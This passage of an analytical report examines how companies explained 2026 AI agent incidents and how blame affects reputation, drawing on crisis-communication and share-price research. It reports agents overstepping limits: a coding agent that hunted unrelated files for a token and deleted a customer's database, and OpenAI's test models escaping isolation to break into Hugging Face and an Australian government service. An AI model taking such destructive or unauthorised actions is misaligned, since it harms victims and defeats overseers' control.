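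When Crane wrote, about 30 hours after the deletion, he believed his newest usable backup was three months old. Railway restored the data that weekend. Crane had also complained that every Railway token gave full access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed but admitted that the company had not made the choice of token obvious.

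Abdelwahab also confirmed Crane's main complaint. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there. Crane wrote much less about PocketOS's own part in the incident. PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and it had no recent backup outside Railway.

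Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, called the agent a "rogue customer AI" in a statement to ABC News (reproduced in Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The phrase associates the agent with the customer rather than with Railway, though Cooper also acknowledged the missing delay. He said that Railway had restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, but that figure excludes the day or more Crane had already waited for an answer.

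Cursor and Anthropic were the companies best placed to explain why the agent had ignored its written rules. ABC News asked both for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). When four companies share responsibility, some can easily keep quiet while the others argue.

### OpenAI's "unprecedented" incident

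OpenAI's first post about the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 July 2026, described an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and the company repeated "unprecedented" in a statement three days later. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that OpenAI had still not explained how failures in its own controls might have let the attack happen.

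Some critics saw OpenAI's post as advertising. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, wrote that the post let OpenAI show off a frightening ability while presenting itself as responsible.

Those who saw OpenAI's post as publicity had a point, because it included a chart of how well OpenAI's and other models performed in simulated hacking and encouraged security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. But OpenAI also admitted that it had deliberately run the test without its usual safeguards, which a company interested only in publicity would probably have left out.

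Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose company was the victim, also thought the attack was new, calling it "unprecedented" when he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). OpenAI's claim has held up fairly well on severity, since the company has not reported anything worse.

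OpenAI's July post is less convincing as an explanation. OpenAI wrote that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment", although its staff had seen that isolation fail in May. It also credited its security team with discovering the activity. That credit was defensible but flattering, since the team's alert came three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

In July, Hutchins, one of OpenAI's harshest critics, complained that the company used weak sandboxes and monitored its models too loosely. In August, OpenAI announced plans to strengthen its research infrastructure, monitoring, alignment training and incident response. Within about five weeks, its explanation had moved much closer to Hutchins's.

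### Why "rogue AI" both alarms and excuses

The word "rogue" came from news organisations, including the German broadcaster DW, and not from OpenAI's July post. DW's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as describing only a "significant security incident". The media researcher Johannes Klingebiel nevertheless told Straight Arrow that the companies seemed to be blaming the model rather than admitting "we messed up with our experiment".

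The phrase "rogue AI" is alarming because it suggests a machine that nobody can control. That suggestion can also excuse the company, since people tend to blame others less for things they could not control. The phrase also draws attention away from whoever gave the machine its access. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that an agent's power always comes from people, who choose the model, connect it to tools and decide when it needs approval.

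Air Canada tried to deny responsibility for its chatbot's answer in a small-claims case in British Columbia. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

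Air Canada's first explanation was fairly candid. An employee admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it. At the tribunal, the airline argued instead that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, wrote that this "in effect" treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The airline did not use those words, and its actual argument was arguably stranger, because it would also have excused mistakes by human staff. Rivers held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian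 dollars, including interest and fees.

Rivers's reasoning in the small-claims ruling is useful because it did not depend on whether anyone had told the chatbot to give that answer. The airline had put the chatbot on its website and been careless about what the chatbot told customers, and that was enough to make it liable. However, a small-claims ruling about a refund does not bind courts elsewhere, and giving wrong information is very different from hacking.

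Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was asked about OpenAI's break-in at an Australian government website at a conference in Austin on 25 September 2026. He said he would "resist this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and compared an agent to a hammer, whose user should suffer the consequences. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) also quotes his claim that, according to audit trails, agents said to have broken loose "were instructed to go do things and they did it".

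Ferguson is right that companies should answer for their agents, but his description of the facts does not fit the main cases. OpenAI's model was looking for figures on medicine spending when it broke into the Australian service, and nobody has produced an instruction to hack that service. His description fits the Hugging Face case somewhat better, because OpenAI had told those agents to hack, though only to hack the practice targets.

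The hammer comparison could even help companies avoid responsibility. If a company is responsible only for what it instructed, it can defend itself by showing that it gave no instruction. That rule would work poorly for unauthorised actions, which by definition nobody directed. A rule based on reasonable care, like the one Rivers applied, would still apply to a company that left a powerful token within an agent's reach.

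Ferguson's record also suggests that he would not hold developers liable for everything their products do. Brinsa recalls Ferguson's 2024 dissent in a case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews. Ferguson argued that a company should be liable for a customer's misuse only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would break the law. In Austin, he suggested that the FTC could use its existing authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches to act against AI developers, according to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*.

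The fact that a company didn't instruct its AI to act may matter more in criminal law. Hutchins pointed out that a hacking charge depends on whether someone knowingly broke in, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, similarly suggests that consumer protection law covers what autonomous agents do, while criminal hacking laws may not reach as far. A company can therefore have a defence to a criminal charge and still owe its victims compensation.

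### When the machine's choice is the cause

Companies that attribute an incident to the agent's choice are sometimes right. At PocketOS, the token allowed the agent to delete the database but doesn't explain why it did. The agent had responded to a login problem by searching unrelated files for another way in, which ordinary software does not do. Abdelwahab, whose company had good reason to stress the customer's mistakes, wrote that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that it "decided that deletion was a reasonable step".

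Saying this publicly can help other companies. A company that reads about Amazon's misconfigured access controls might check its own. If it also knows that a coding agent may respond to a problem by deleting a whole environment, it can require human approval for deletions. Crane wrote that he published his account because other founders and engineers needed to know what had happened, and it had more than 6.8 million views within days. Hugging Face gave a similar warning in July when it announced that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack on it "end to end".

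Blaming a person is not necessarily more honest than blaming the AI. Amazon sells Kiro, so it had an interest in playing down the agent's role. OpenAI sells access to highly capable models, so critics could suspect it of playing up what its models had done. Outsiders should be about equally sceptical of both companies' explanations.

A company's repairs can reveal more about what it thinks went wrong than its first statement does. Amazon blamed a user but now requires a second person to review access to live systems. Cooper blamed a customer's AI but changed Railway's own interface. These changes suggest that both companies thought their controls had contributed. They don't suggest that the controls were the only cause, because companies fix what they control, and Railway could not retrain Claude.

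A useful explanation can be short, but it covers both what the agent did without permission and why the company's controls allowed it. Masad, for example, wrote that Replit's agent had deleted data from a live database while working in development, and that this should never have been possible.

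## What such incidents do to a company's reputation

A good explanation can limit the damage to a company's reputation, but how much it helps depends on the audience, and the same incident can hurt a company with some groups and help it with others. Customers mostly want to know whether the product is safe. Investors think about future profits. Staff and recruits consider whether they want to work there, and regulators decide how far to trust the company's word. Other developers may worry that new rules will follow, or see a chance to win business.

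Researchers have studied customers and investors much more than the other groups. Most of their work concerns product recalls, data breaches and simple computer programs, so applying it to AI agents takes some guesswork.

### How blame affects reputation

The communication researcher Timothy Coombs developed the best-known theory in this field, situational crisis communication theory. Its main idea is that a crisis damages a company's reputation to the extent that people hold the company responsible. People blame a company least when it is a victim, for instance when somebody tampers with its products. They blame it more for an accident, such as an equipment failure it could not easily have foreseen. They blame it most for a crisis it could have prevented, especially if it knowingly took a risk. A record of similar crises adds to the blame, as does a history of treating people badly.

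Coombs advises companies to match their response to the blame they face. In every case, the company should first tell people how to protect themselves. If it was a victim, doing this and expressing concern may be enough. After an accident, it can fairly point out that it meant no harm or had little control. After a preventable crisis, or an accident that resembles earlier ones, it should apologise and offer compensation.

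In July 2026 the break-in at Hugging Face could still be seen as an accident with a new technology, though OpenAI had already admitted running the test without its usual safeguards. By late August the public knew that staff had seen warning signs in May and June, which made the crisis look preventable. By September OpenAI also had a record of incidents, and Marcus (2026) began *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes* by listing the attacks on Hugging Face, the German site and the Australian government. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote that OpenAI had "dragged their feet" over disclosure and accused it of calling attacks "interactions". On Coombs's theory, stressing how new the problem was would have done little good by then, and the apology to Australia was a more suitable response.

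*Reflections on a meta-analysis*, a commentary on the research testing the theory, acknowledges that the theory has limits. In many of the tests, people read a short story about a company and rate the company straight away, so the results can't show whether a customer will cancel a contract six months later. The theory is also less useful for regulators, because an official who can demand a company's logs will probably care more about their contents than about the tone of an apology.

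### Announcing the bad news first

In crisis research, "stealing thunder" means revealing one's own wrongdoing before somebody else does. According to *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024), legal, marketing and psychological research has found that people judge a wrongdoer more kindly if they hear the news from the wrongdoer first.

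The benefit of disclosing first depends on the company's existing reputation. *Softening the blow* (2013) found that companies with a poor reputation suffered considerably less when they broke the bad news themselves, because doing so made them seem more trustworthy. For companies with a good reputation, it made no difference who broke the news.

*An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure* found that disclosing a crisis first helped a brand keep customers' trust when it had done something morally wrong, but not when its product was harmful. It is hard to know whether customers would see an AI agent's break-in as a sign of a reckless company or a faulty product. Who announced it might matter only to those who see recklessness.

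Lee's *Weathering the crisis* found that disclosing a crisis first worked better on people who did not notice that the message was trying to persuade them, and on people already attached to the brand. It did not make the crisis seem less severe. Zhou and Shin's *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western countries and concluded that the tactic may not be equally effective across cultures.

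These findings suggest that OpenAI had something to gain from being the first to announce the Medicare breach, but it left that to Australia's prime minister. OpenAI was already the country's 19th most distrusted brand before the breach, according to Information Age's *Australians may love genAI, but we don’t trust it*. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI identified itself before anyone else named it, but critics thought its post read like an advertisement. If many readers agreed, Lee's result implies that OpenAI got less credit for its candour than it might have.

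Companies often hesitate to speak first because they don't yet know what happened. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues tested a possible solution. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian undergraduates read about a politician whose team had accepted a donation from a banned source. Some students learned this from an oversight committee and others from the politician. In some versions, the politician also explained why he was confessing or how his team had found the donation. When the researchers combined the results with those of five similar experiments, they found that either explanation made the wrongdoer seem more trustworthy and credible, but no more expert.

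A company could also say how it discovered the problem on the first day of an investigation, even if it can't explain the cause. But the researchers say such details help only if they reflect well on whoever is confessing. Anthropic would have had to explain that it searched its records because a competitor had just owned up. The experiments were also about individuals such as politicians and doctors, and people may be less forgiving of a large company.

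Lawyers may object to all of this. *How to tell the crisis* describes a well-established tension between a company's lawyers and its crisis team, which tends to favour quick and full disclosure. California's use of OpenAI's own disclosures in its lawsuit will probably strengthen the lawyers' case.

### Whether people forgive a program more easily than a person

If blame drives the damage, a company might suffer less when a machine makes the mistake. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) tested this in a series of experiments. Participants read that either a computer program or a company's employees had made a mistake.

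In two experiments, people were kinder to a company when a program was at fault than when managers were. In one, 403 adults read about an investment firm. They rated the firm 4.55 on average if a program had lost customers' money and 3.63 if a manager had. The ratings did not differ significantly when nobody had made a mistake. In the other experiment, 157 adults could donate part of their 150-cent payment through an electronics company that had run an offensive advertisement. They gave about 21 cents on average if a program had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

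These effects are small to moderate. Most of the gaps in people's ratings were between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers varied. According to Srinivasan and Abi, participants judged the brand less harshly because they thought a program was less capable than a person of intending and acting, and so held it less responsible.

The advantage disappeared when the program seemed more human. The table shows the company's average rating in four experiments, where higher is better.

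| The mistake | Ordinary program | More humanlike version | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investment firm lost customers' money | 4.25 | 3.74 (the program was called Charles) | 3.63 |
| Twitter showed users offensive posts | 4.76 | 4.21 (the program learned from data) | 4.20 |
| A university wrongly rejected applicants | 4.46 (it used test scores) | 3.76 (it judged personality) | 3.99 for test scores, 4.28 for personality |
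| A fashion retailer's stylist chose unsuitable clothes | 3.82 | 3.41 (it interacted with customers) | 3.37 without interaction, 3.48 with it |

In the university experiment, people were harsher on the institution when a program had misjudged applicants' personalities than when an employee had.

AI agents tend to have all four of these features. Many have names, such as Claude or Kiro, and they learn from data, talk with their users and make judgements that have no single right answer. A company that blames its agent should therefore expect little of the forgiveness that people give to ordinary software. In McCombs School of Business' *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan warns that giving a program a name and a personality is risky, and that a company that does so should plan for what it will do when something goes wrong.

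In another experiment, 368 adults were told about a car recall caused by an error at Fiat Chrysler. When a program was to blame, they rated the company 4.71 if it promised more technological supervision and 4.13 if it promised more supervision by managers. Srinivasan advises that companies relying on human supervision may be wiser not to publicise it.

Playing down human supervision would be a mistake for an AI developer, even if customers find it less reassuring, because regulators and victims reasonably want to know whether a person can stop the system. After July, OpenAI promised both automatic and human supervision, with monitors that page human responders.

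No participant in these experiments judged a program that had ignored an instruction or had attacked a company that had never used it. The experiments also predate today's agents, and people who have since spent years talking to chatbots may think differently about what a program can intend. The experiments are decent evidence that humanlike software attracts more blame, but a weak guide to how much blame a company would face for an unauthorised action.

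### What share prices show

To measure how investors react to news about a company, researchers estimate how its shares would have moved without the news, usually from how the shares normally move with the market. They then add up the differences between the actual and estimated returns over a few days around the news.

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, used this method on 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger effect, an average short-term loss of 21.04%. But it covers only five US firms, so one or two disasters could account for most of that loss, and the average is surely higher than the loss from a typical AI incident. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days.

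Security breaches have been studied more, and the estimated losses are smaller. *Analysing The Impact Of A DDoS Attack Announcement On Victim Stock Prices* (2018) cites research on 22 incidents, which found that stock prices fell by an average of 2.9% over two days and 3.6% over three. It also cites later work on 258 breaches, which found significant losses before the attacks of 11 September 2001 but not afterwards. Some losses may last, since *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites an estimated loss of 3.5% over a year.

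*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Marechal, Celeny and colleagues, reports the most sceptical result. It covers incidents from 2012 to 2022 and finds no statistically significant effect across the market, after correcting for the way share prices become more erratic around big news and the tendency of companies' shares to move together. Ignoring either can make chance movements look like a real effect. A particular company can still lose a great deal after a bad breach, but an ordinary breach seems to cost shareholders little.

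Nobody can repeat this exercise for OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded. Nor were Anthropic's when it disclosed its hacking incidents. Meta and Amazon are listed, but the incidents they blamed on engineers were tiny compared with the companies' other business.

A researcher could look at listed companies that depend on OpenAI, such as its suppliers. Marcus suggested that the affair might damage the reputation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. But these companies' shares also respond to other news, and incidents at one AI company can affect its rivals. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains how effects on rivals can distort estimates of a company's loss. If bad news about the chipmaker Intel lifts the shares of its rival AMD, an industry index that includes AMD rises too, and measuring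 Intel against that index overstates its loss.

### OpenAI since July 2026

Customers do not seem to have abandoned OpenAI. The ChatGPT app had reached a billion monthly users in June, according to Sostav's *Пользователи больше всего довольны Claude*. In August, Search Engine Journal's *AI Brand Preference Now Splits By Generation* reported that ChatGPT was still the preferred AI tool of every age group in a US survey by the polling firm YouGov, chosen by 44.4% of the youngest adult users and 24.5% of the oldest. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Leaps To No. 5 Brand In Loyalty* (2026) appeared in mid-September, eight weeks after OpenAI admitted its role.

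None of these figures compares the same measure before and after the incident, and rankings published in August or September may rest partly on earlier answers. Interest in Claude was also growing before July. The share of the youngest adults who would consider using it rose from 14.2% to 28.1% in the second quarter, so a later shift from ChatGPT to Claude might have nothing to do with Hugging Face.

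Business customers might react more strongly than people who use ChatGPT at home, because they give agents access to their own systems. There appears to be no public count of contracts that OpenAI lost or won because of the incident. Cancellations would be hard to interpret anyway, since companies also switch suppliers over price and performance.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The poll also found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, but a three-point change in a poll of this size could easily be due to chance.

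In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view. Another October poll, for ABC News and The Washington Post, found that 57% thought AI was bad for society. The gap between this and the 39% in September's Reuters poll probably reflects how the pollsters asked more than a sharp turn against AI, because the Reuters poll left many more people undecided.

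The ABC and Washington Post poll also found that 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% who saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A single poll can't establish whether the summer's break-ins caused this concern, because it can't show what people would have answered in June.

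All these polls asked about AI in general, not OpenAI, and other events may have influenced the answers. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over the danger to humanity, and AI companies called for a slowdown. Residents were fighting new data centres, and the midterm election campaign was under way. Some of the unease may have hurt Anthropic as much as OpenAI. People can also dislike the industry and keep using its products. In the same October poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally.

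The effect may be easier to measure in Australia, where the research firm Roy Morgan regularly ranks individual companies. It surveys 1,500 to 2,000 people a month, according to Inside Retail's *Optus replaces Woolworths as Australia’s least-trusted brand*. OpenAI dropped seven places in the ranking for the year to March 2026, putting it among the 20 most distrusted brands for the first time. About 10.5 million Australians were still using ChatGPT. Roy Morgan's chief executive, Michele Levine, told Information Age that distrust doesn't make everyone stop using a product, but leaves the brand with "lower forgiveness" when good alternatives appear.

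Roy Morgan's next release, *Bunnings is Australia's most trusted brand; but distrust continues to grow*, reported on 24 August that distrust of OpenAI was still growing, but its results apparently cover the year to June, before the break-in. The following release, on 26 November, reported growing distrust of technology brands more widely. If it follows the same pattern, it covers the year to September, which includes only about a week of answers from after the prime minister announced the Medicare breach. The results for 2027 should be more informative, though they will also reflect whatever else OpenAI has done by then.

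There is even less evidence about the effect on staff. The three dismissed researchers described fear among their former colleagues, and CBS News reports that some safety researchers at AI companies have resigned publicly because they did not want to contribute to the technology's risks. But people were leaving AI companies over safety long before July, and the dismissals may have discouraged more recruits than the break-in did. Figures on how many candidates turned down job offers from OpenAI before and after each event would be useful, but none appear to be public.

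Regulators' distrust is easier to see, since California has sued OpenAI and the Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents. A lawsuit is an imperfect measure of reputation, though, because officials may have a duty to act whatever they think of a company. Losing regulators' trust can still be the most damaging part of an incident, as Cruise found when California suspended its permits.

Other developers mostly treated the incident as a dispute about policy. Straight Arrow reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to help respond to the attack because the safety limits on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic got in the way. This gave supporters of open models, which anyone can download and run, a strong example. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that many large companies signed an open letter on 24 July urging the US government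 not to ban open models. Three days later, dozens of companies led by Nvidia announced an alliance to build open tools for cyber defence.

OpenAI signed the letter after it was published, but Anthropic did not. Within days of admitting the break-in, OpenAI had joined many of its competitors in a political campaign. Even Hugging Face, the victim, wanted to keep working with OpenAI. According to ITPro, its chief executive asked OpenAI for computing power and for details of the attack that others in the industry could study.

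### Why recalls and data breaches are imperfect comparisons

An AI system that breaks into another company is less obedient than its developer promised, but the break-in may also show customers that the system is more capable than they realised, and they might pay for that ability. A product recall, by contrast, shows customers only that a product is worse than they thought.

Investors respond to news about what AI can do. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined share prices around major model releases and found evidence that some companies' shares are especially sensitive to progress in AI. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looked at a small group of companies around an AI announcement in February 2026 and found that shares fell most at those whose revenue the technology most directly threatened. If OpenAI had been listed in July, investors' alarm about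 its controls might have offset their excitement about its models. Its share price would then have barely moved, and a researcher could easily have mistaken that for indifference.

The break-in was probably a weaker advertisement than it first seemed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reports that researchers found the attack noisy, old-fashioned and possible to stop. Most businesses also aren't looking for an agent that can hack. A firm that wants help with its accounts needs an agent that stays within the limits it is given, and the July break-in gave that firm a reason to worry. Security teams looking for a capable model might have been more impressed.

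An advertisement aimed at buyers can also frighten the public. Klingebiel, the media researcher, told Straight Arrow that the backlash against AI, including protests against data centres, was "self-made", because executives keep telling people how dangerous and powerful their products are. This is plausible, though people also have other reasons to object to data centres near their homes.

Recalls and data breaches also usually harm a company's own customers, whereas OpenAI's agents mostly harmed outsiders. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails lost nothing when an agent got into Hugging Face, so they had less reason to leave than someone whose bank had leaked their data. Customers did suffer in the case of Optus, an Australian telephone company, which became the country's most distrusted brand in the year to March 2026 after an outage of the emergency number led to deaths.

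Research on recalls and breaches should therefore apply best when an agent harms the people who pay for it, as Replit's did when it deleted a customer's database. Predictions based on that research are probably too high for the number of customers a developer will lose when its agents attack strangers. The research also offers little evidence about the anger of people who never chose to use the product, and who can express it only through politicians, regulators and the courts.
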